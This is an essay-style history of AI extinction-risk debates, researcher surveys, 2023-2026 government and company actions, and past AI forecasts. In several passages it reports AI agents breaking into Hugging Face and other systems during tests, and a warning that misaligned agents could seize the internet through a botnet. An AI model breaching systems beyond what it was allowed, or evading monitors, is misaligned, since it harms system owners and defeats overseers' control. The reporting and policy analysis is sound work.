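The distraction argument can be at least partly tested. If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should become less concerned about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about present harm. A summary by DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich, describes three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about that threat but no less worried about present harm, which concerned them more whichever headlines they read. In a statement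 from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risk was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, because the researchers randomly assigned what people read. It is much weaker evidence about money and law. A person can worry about two things at once, but foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time. The people who make these decisions are also few and unusual, so a sample of the public may be a poor guide to them. An experiment with headlines also can't reproduce years of news coverage. Finding out whether safety research takes money from research on present harm would require following grants and bills over several years and estimating what would have happened otherwise.

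A smaller study suggests that the risk of extinction doesn't hold the public's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to learn how to get the public involved in governing AI. Messages about existential risk did the least to mobilize people, and messages about jobs and children did the most. If that is right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harm. Extinction stories are also less likely to be crowding out the public's other worries, though they could still crowd out other concerns among funders.

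### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the two groups of researchers were by looking at who had written papers together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. The two fields were almost the same size: 2,874 papers matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. Among people who had written at least two of the papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between members of the same group. If authors had chosen collaborators without regard to group, about half would have been.

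The division is real, but the 83.1 per cent figure overstates it. By the same keyword method, 51 per cent of these authors had worked on both safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' collaborations were within their own camp. These figures yield exactly 83.1 per cent overall if collaborations with authors who worked on both subjects are left out, so the 83.1 per cent probably describes only authors who worked on one. But some authors may have been counted as working on both because of a stray keyword, so the 51 per cent may exaggerate how much the fields overlap.

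Roytburg and Miller also call the contact between the camps fragile. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that 58 per cent of these chains ran through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors, as in other sciences. The lengths of the chains are better evidence of separation, since five links or fewer connected 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent after shuffling.

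The separation between the two camps is not evidence that one harms the other. People who never write together may still read each other's work, and the study did not look at citations, grants or most of what AI companies publish. It does suggest that each group may be missing methods the other already has. Someone auditing a face classifier that fails on darker-skinned women could use safety researchers' tools for examining the inside of a neural network to find out why. Safety researchers who want a machine to follow "human values" could learn from ethics researchers how to ask the people affected what they value. Roytburg and Miller recommend both, along with joint conferences and tests that cover both kinds of problem.

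### Sorting risks without the two labels

Several researchers had tried to end the quarrel before the pause letter. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and argued that they had a common opponent in researchers who built AI for its intellectual interest and gave little thought to its effects. He thought both sides would gain if more researchers cared about society, and that emphasizing near-term AI would often be wise because more people were interested in it. This is sensible advice for persuading researchers, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two proposals.

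Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge University, argued in 2019 that it was a mistake to separate present harms from long-term risks, because some present problems grow into long-term ones. If courts come to depend on scores that nobody can explain, for example, they will find it harder to question more capable systems later. Work on explaining today's scores could therefore help with future systems too. That won't always be true, since a method that explains a score based on a few dozen questionnaire answers may be useless on a model with a trillion parameters.

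Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out in 2020 that people who say "long-term" may mean any of four things: that the AI is much more capable than today's, that its effects will come late or last long, that those effects are uncertain, or that they are extreme. These often go together, as they do in Bostrom's argument, but they don't have to. A government could use the face recognition of 2018 to watch its opponents so closely that nobody could ever remove it from power. That harm could begin at once, with existing technology, and still be as permanent as those Bostrom worried about. Conversely, a much more capable machine might do only limited harm, such as putting some translators out of work.

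This is the most useful of the three proposals because it shows that the two sides disagree about how likely extinction is and whether anyone yet knows enough to prevent it, though hardly anyone denies that extinction would be worse than a biased score.

Dates have become even less useful for separating present harm from long-term risk as some forecasts have moved closer. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, criticizes two publications from the same year, the scenario "AI 2027" and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He reads both as claiming that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. That reading is too strong, because the scenario has a second ending in which people survive and the book doesn't commit to a date. But some people who worry about extinction do now expect the danger within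 years. If a judge in 2026 sentences someone to ten years in prison partly on the basis of a risk score, that "present" harm will continue past the dates when they expect the "long-term" one.

El Louadi attacks the chain of reasoning that runs from Good's intelligence explosion to Bostrom's machine with the wrong goals, rather than objecting that the danger is too far away. In 2015 Ng could treat the problem as remote, comparing it to overpopulation on Mars. A sceptic who now faces a near-term forecast has to argue that the forecast is wrong, which can be checked within a few years.

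## 2023 to 2026: the warning reaches governments and AI companies

Before 2023, warnings that AI might cause human extinction came mostly from philosophers, independent theorists and a minority of researchers. By the end of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies were saying that their industry was moving too fast to be safe, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each delayed the training of their own models. Governments took up the warning in 2023, but from 2025 the American government cared more about staying ahead of China.

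### From the pause letter to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Russell, Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause voluntarily. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. The big technology companies, including Musk's, pressed forward, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?* recounts.

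In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. He had long thought that machines more intelligent than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, but he had changed his mind, partly because digital networks can share what they learn. If a thousand copies of a model are each trained on different books and then pool the changes to their weights, every copy has learned from all the books, whereas people can pass on what they learn only by talking or writing. This is a good reason to expect machines to acquire more knowledge than any person, but it doesn't show that they would be hard to control. For that, Hinton relied on arguments like Omohundro's about subgoals.

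Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The statement called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority" but gave no probability, date or remedy, so people who put the risk at 1 per cent and people who put it at 80 per cent could both sign it. The signatures made the worry respectable, but they are weak evidence of how worried the signatories were or what they would give up to reduce the risk.

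The British government held the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken ciphers. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States set up institutes to test such models. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to state in advance what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Each company set its own level, and nobody could penalize a company for breaking its promise.

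### What AI researchers answered

Open letters don't show how common a worry is, because people who disagree don't sign. AI Impacts has tried to measure this by surveying researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences, with much the same questions each time. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the third survey as a rerun of those of 2016 and 2022. One question asked researchers to suppose that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

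| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Median chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) called the 2023 survey the largest of its kind. The survey also contained more direct questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a few people gave very high answers.

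Small changes in wording changed the answers a great deal. Another group of respondents estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent when the question didn't mention a cause. Both medians can't be right, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause seems to have doubled the typical answer. Forecasts of dates were just as sensitive to wording. According to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, researchers in 2023 expected human-level performance 13 or 48 years sooner than they had the year before, depending on how AI Impacts phrased the question.

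The low response rate is a separate problem, since 85 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey did not answer. AI Impacts paid people to take part and told them little about the content beforehand, so that worried researchers would have no special reason to reply. It argues in its *FAQ* that critics have underestimated how robust the method is. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. If we take the lower figure and assume that nobody who did not answer would have agreed, the share among everyone contacted falls to about 6 per cent. If they were half as likely to agree as the respondents, it is about 22 per cent.

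In an extreme example of the effect of self-selection, people attending a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to an adapted version of the direct question before the event began.

The surveys therefore support the claim that a sizeable minority of people who publish AI research think extinction is a real possibility, and that this was already so in 2016. They don't establish that the risk is 5 per cent, because nobody can measure it and being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. Famous researchers disagree even more than the survey respondents do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of "doom" from less than 0.01 per cent for LeCun to 10–20 per cent for Hinton, 10–25 per cent for Amodei and over 95 per cent for Yudkowsky, though they did not all mean the same thing by the word.

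AI Impacts conducted a fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The answers can't reflect anything that researchers learned from the incidents of 2026.

### Governments and Anthropic pull back

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. At the next summit, in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, though British officials complained that the text said too little about national security and global governance. Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and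 Innovation. Both institutes continued to test models, so their work changed less than the governments' language.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. In 2023 the company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

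There is a case for this, since a careful company that pauses may only hand the lead to a careless one. But if every company reasons this way, none will pause in a close race, when a hurried mistake is most likely. Moravec and Vinge had predicted that competition would have this effect. The timing was also awkward, because Amodei had published a very long warning about imminent risks only a month earlier (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*).

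### The companies ask to slow down

In July 2026 a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" urged preparations for a possible slowdown, and the blogger thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, described a long debate about when one would be wise. That month OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon disclosed break-ins by their own models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, on models it planned to release, while it secured its research systems. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold.

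*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because, Amodei wrote, it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was describing, from inside an AI company, the early part of Good's intelligence explosion. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

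He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei also thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. In his view, studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". McCarthy had similarly argued in the 1970s that safety techniques should wait for a better understanding of intelligence. Amodei had more evidence that the time for this work had come, since he could name systems that had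 misbehaved. But he understated how much people could have done in 2023, as his own 2016 list had proposed useful experiments on systems far weaker than GPT-4.

NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) names Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella as supporters of a slowdown, though they had different ideas about how to achieve it. Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI on the same terms. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this didn't commit him to any policy. Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns.

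### The White House accord

The following day Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single page on which the companies voluntarily agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems
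- a team inside the company that checks whether those controls work
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and sees that someone fixes the problems

The accord is not a law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one hired a much stricter auditor. The signatories did say that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws", according to the text reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The four layers resemble Amodei's first step, but they don't limit how fast anyone may build more capable models.

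On the same day, Trump ordered federal officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. Good's successors had used that term for machines far more intelligent than any person, but under the order it also covers software such as chatbots on government websites. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who were to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027.

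### A delay and a proposed ceiling

In November METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published a report based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with Anthropic's staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes him as saying that no particular incident prompted the decision. He called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*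 (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety, security and compliance, and that more than a hundred others were following. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei admitted they would make up for some of the lost time, but the delay was still close to what Anthropic had stopped promising to do in February.

Amodei (2026) asked for a federal law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay accompanying the announcement: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on self-improvement, and pacing. One of the limits would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

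This rule applies directly to Good's argument, in which each machine designs the next. A 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year. The rule doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, so it gives people time to inspect a new model but doesn't ensure they will find what is wrong with it.

A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become compared with people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved. At the first limit, a company would have to show that people could still monitor what its models were doing.

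They suggested basing the limits largely on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p₁*, *p₂*, … *pₙ* to the *n* words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*)

If the model gave the first word a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, the product would be 1/16 and the perplexity 4, as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely words. A better model that gave both words 1/2 would score 2. Perplexity is precise, but it may miss what matters most about a dangerous system. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

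### Why some people oppose slowing down

LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to build a different kind of AI, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. They learn to predict words and, in his view, have no adequate model of the physical world and cannot really plan. He has also argued that their errors accumulate. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, and its chance of completing 1,000 is almost zero.

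But a system that tests its work can recover from mistakes, so the calculation applies better to a chatbot writing one answer than to an AI agent that runs a program and reads the error message. The agents that attacked Hugging Face combined stolen passwords with a flaw that its engineers didn't know about. LeCun may still be right about human-level intelligence. If so, his argument is a strong reply to Good but a much weaker one to Wiener, whose warning requires only a machine that is better than its operators at one task.

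The psychologist Gary Marcus also doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI, and in November 2024 he called the idea "just a fantasy". At the time, some people in the industry thought progress was levelling off, which METR's 2026 findings make hard to believe. His complaint that the models are unreliable, because they state falsehoods confidently and fail in unfamiliar situations, has held up better. That complaint doesn't justify carrying on as before. Marcus signed the 2023 pause letter, and a company that can't get its model to stay within its instructions has a reliability problem whether or not the model is close to AGI.

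Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disputed the need for all companies to slow down together. ETV Bharat reported in September that he pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security. By this reasoning, the industry doesn't need a shared limit on its pace if each company holds back models that aren't ready. That works when a company can see the problem and would itself suffer from it, but less well when the danger falls mainly on outsiders or the company discovers it only after a model has broken into someone else's computers.

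NPR quotes Trump as writing that fears of AI going rogue were overblown and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". But the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance, according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Trump's objection has some force against the longer slowdown Amodei wants. In September Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment. In November he said American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up at most a quarter of that lead, but a year's delay would use up all of it unless China slowed down too. Amodei therefore wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and prevent the theft of American models, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s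 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, would rather negotiate a freeze with China, which would remove the problem if both sides could verify it.

### Whether the companies warn out of self-interest

Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and it raised $81 billion in November, the largest such sale on record. Critics had a plausible case that a slowdown would benefit the company. Maya Mikhailov, who runs a smaller AI company, said in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models anyway, so the leading companies could save billions on training and keep selling their existing models. New rules might also hurt the cheaper Chinese and freely downloadable models that undercut them. Big Technology's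 *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reported in 2025 that some people in Silicon Valley already thought he wanted to shut out the competition.

Smaller firms made a similar complaint to NPR. David Bellamy, of the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, said his institute's model was about six months behind the leaders and that whoever was ahead when a freeze began would dominate the market. He is right about a freeze that binds everyone, but if only the leaders stop, as Anthropic did in November, his institute would have time to catch up. Four customers have also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that they illegally agreed to slow down. Amodei had conceded in September that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need the government's support.

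The companies' sacrifices are hard to measure. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its delay. Share prices rise for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't expect the six-week delay to do the company serious harm.

But Amodei was publishing on AI accidents in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Hinton gave up his job at Google before he began warning the public, and many of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys had no AI company to protect. The law Amodei proposes would also apply to Anthropic, allowing regulators to block its models and making it liable for harm it caused through carelessness. When Anthropic weakened its safety pledge in February, it was under competitive pressure to go faster.

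Self-interest therefore does not explain the warnings very well. It is a better reason to distrust remedies that companies design and supervise themselves, and people who are more afraid of AI than Amodei is also distrust them. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised the promise of embedded evaluators but wrote that in practice the companies had not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

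## How the predicted dates turned out

How urgent it is to slow AI down depends partly on how soon much more capable systems will arrive. Since 1950, people have been predicting when that will happen. Most of the predicted dates that have passed were too early, some by decades, but a few forecasts were about right and some recent ones were too late.

Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) contains the four predictions that people now quote most often as failures. Simon presented them in a banquet speech in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957 and allowed ten years, so they expired in November 1967. The table compares them with other dated forecasts from the same decades and later. If a forecast gave a range of dates, the error is measured from the end of the range. "At least" means that the event had still not happened in late 2026.

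| Forecast | Date given | What happened | Too early by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: after five minutes, judges mistake a machine for a person 30% of the time | about 2000 | A chatbot clearly passed in 2025 | about 25 years |
| Simon and Newell: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 | 30 years |
| Simon and Newell: a computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1967 | 1976, 1996 or 2026, depending on what counts | 9, 29 or 59 years |
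| Simon and Newell: critics accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | No agreed date, perhaps 1997 | about 30 years |
| Simon and Newell: most psychological theories are programs or statements about them | 1967 | Partly true from the late 1970s | 10 years or more |
| Good, 1959: a really useful artificial brain | 1972–1988 | Chatbots from 2022, on a generous reading | about 34 years |
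| Wiener's friends, 1960: master-level chess | 1970–1985 | Programs reached it in the early 1980s | correct |
| Good (1962): machine oracles transform society | 1978 | Not yet | at least 48 years |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | by 2000 | Not yet | at least 26 years |
| Simon, 1965: machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Not yet | at least 41 years |
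| Michie's poll, 1972: human-level intelligence (median answer) | 2022 | Not by then | at least 4 years |
| Moravec, 1988: a $10 million computer as powerful as a brain | before 2010 | About 2003, by his estimate of the brain | correct |
| Moravec, 1988: robots with human intelligence are common | 2038 | Open | – |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open | – |
| Joy, 2000: computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot | 2030 | Open | – |

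Some people already call the best systems of 2026 AGI. If they are right, Michie's poll was off by about four years, and the errors in the other predictions hardly change.

In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges held five-minute typed conversations with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the same time, and took the program for the person 73 per cent of the time. That was 25 years later than Turing forecast in 1950. In 1952 he estimated that passing a test with no questions barred would take at least a hundred years, which may prove too long.

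In 1964, Minsky predicted that computers would "in many ways" be smarter than people within thirty years. This forecast is impossible to score, because computers were already better than people at arithmetic.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

Simon said in his speech that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", and he did not claim that the work was nearly finished. He thought the programs would improve rapidly because researchers now understood how people solve problems for which no systematic method exists. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the speech at length.

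His chess prediction had an exception, "unless the rules bar it from competition". No computer has ever held the world title, so the natural date to use is May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match.

The prediction about a theorem is harder to date, because it required a computer to both discover and prove an important one. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any map. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements, which a computer checked. The four-colour theorem is famous, but a student had guessed it in 1852, and Appel and Haken designed the proof. Researchers confirmed the theorem in 2005 with a separate proof-checking program.

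In 1996 a program written by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. Mathematicians could read and check the proof themselves. The program found the proof, but a person had posed the problem, and few mathematicians would call the result important.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Some address major mathematical questions, such as where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero, which is closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI supplied proofs of many results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This rules out gaps in the reasoning, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. OpenAI said the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and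 outside mathematicians will need far longer than a few weeks to referee them. The prediction came true in 1996 if finding a proof is enough, but if the theorem must also be important, the most likely date is 2026, provided that the results hold up.

The music prediction seemed a small step in 1957. Simon said in the speech that the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, was already composing, and that a competent judge had found the results "aesthetically interesting". But he didn't say which critics had to be convinced. One possible date is 1997, when an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's program for real Bach. The listeners weren't critics, though, and the piece owed much of its value to the composer it imitated.

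Whether the psychology prediction came true depends on its last few words. Conversable Economist ends it at "qualitative statements", a version that almost any theory in psychology would satisfy. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, give the full wording, "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". They argue that psychologists resisted the idea until they had their own computers. In 1965–66 the computer at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Once personal computers reached laboratories in the late 1970s, psychologists began to describe thinking as information processing. This partly fulfils the prediction, though most of their theories are still not programs.

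Simon never conceded much. When the computer scientist William Rapaport wrote to him for the source of the chess prediction, he replied that all four predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again in the equivalent position (Rapaport and Simon (1998)). He was right that computers would do these things, some of which many people then thought impossible. But he had said "within ten years", and anyone who planned around that date would have been badly misled.

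### Why chess took thirty years

In 1960, Wiener quoted friends working on chess-playing machines who expected a machine to play at master level in 10 to 25 years. Wiener, who was not a chess expert, declined to give his own date. According to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the programs Belle and Cray Blitz earned the first ratings above 2200, the usual threshold for a master, in the early 1980s.

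These friends had allowed themselves a range of fifteen years and chosen a much easier target. Ratings show how much easier. If a player's rating is *x* points below the opponent's, then

expected share of the points = 1 / (1 + 10^(*x*/400))

Kasparov's rating was about 2800, or 600 points above a master's. So a master would expect about 3 points from 100 games against him.

The remaining rise in rating was fairly predictable. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, and even a program that skips moves it can prove irrelevant needs about six times as much computing to look one move further ahead. Ken Thompson, who helped to build Belle, found that each extra move of lookahead added about 200 rating points. A gain of 600 points therefore required looking three moves further ahead, with 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times the computing. If computing power doubles every two years, that increase takes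 between 15 and 16 years, so counting from 1983, it would arrive in about 1998.

The answer is this close partly by luck, because later experiments found that extra search depth helps less as the search gets deeper, and Deep Blue used specially designed chips. Still, someone could have done this calculation in 1983. In 1957 Simon had no strong program to measure, so he had to guess how hard the problem was.

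Sceptics had a mixed record too. In 1968 the Scottish player David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978, and he won. In 1990 Hans Berliner and his colleagues, who had built a leading chess machine, concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion "in any foreseeable time". Deep Blue beat Kasparov seven years later. Its designers had added chess knowledge as well as speed, so Berliner's conclusion may be literally true, but it was a poor guide to what happened. The team that went on to build Deep Blue had projected a rating of 3400, and Regan places the machine's actual strength between that projection and Berliner's forecast.

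### Dates for human-level machines

Good's three forecasts were all too early. The one from 1965 gave a probability of only 60 per cent, so by his own estimate it had a four in ten chance of being wrong. But the three errors are not independent, because all the forecasts rested on his belief that extra machine intelligence would be cheap.

*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015) shows that not everyone in the field was as optimistic as Good and Simon. The median answer in Michie's 1972 poll was fifty years, longer than in nearly all the surveys since, which typically gave thirty to forty. The poll's answer options were widely spaced, so some people who picked fifty may have meant thirty-five. Even so, 63 people answered, while the collection of early predictions that Grace compared them with has only eleven others from before 1980. Famous forecasts are a biased sample, because a researcher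 who expects nothing for fifty years has little reason to announce it, and journalists have little reason to print it.

Moravec made a different mistake, which was to rely on hardware. In *Mind Children* he estimated that matching the brain would take about ten trillion calculations a second, and that a $10 million computer would reach that speed before 2010. Virginia Tech built one for about half that price in 2003, but it was no more intelligent than other computers of its time, because nobody knew what program to run on it. Vinge also relied on hardware, but he set a deadline. His forecast will have failed if nobody has built a superhuman intelligence by the end of 2030.

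### Whether AI is always twenty years away

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this on 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the prediction was a range, the year given a 50 per cent chance if it was stated as a probability, and the median if it came from a group. If a forecaster gave a date only for something less or more advanced than human-level AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

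The predictions disagreed widely, often by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of them as expert, and 21 of those put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. The two researchers also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

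Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. People still repeat this conclusion, but it came from a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column they used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Good, Moravec and three other people therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error.

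Armstrong then recounted the predictions by profession:

| Who made the prediction | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The joke is about half true of people who work on AGI and much less true of other AI researchers. People who think AGI is near are more likely to make it their career, which could explain the difference even if nobody was biased. These percentages come from small groups and don't show which group was more accurate.

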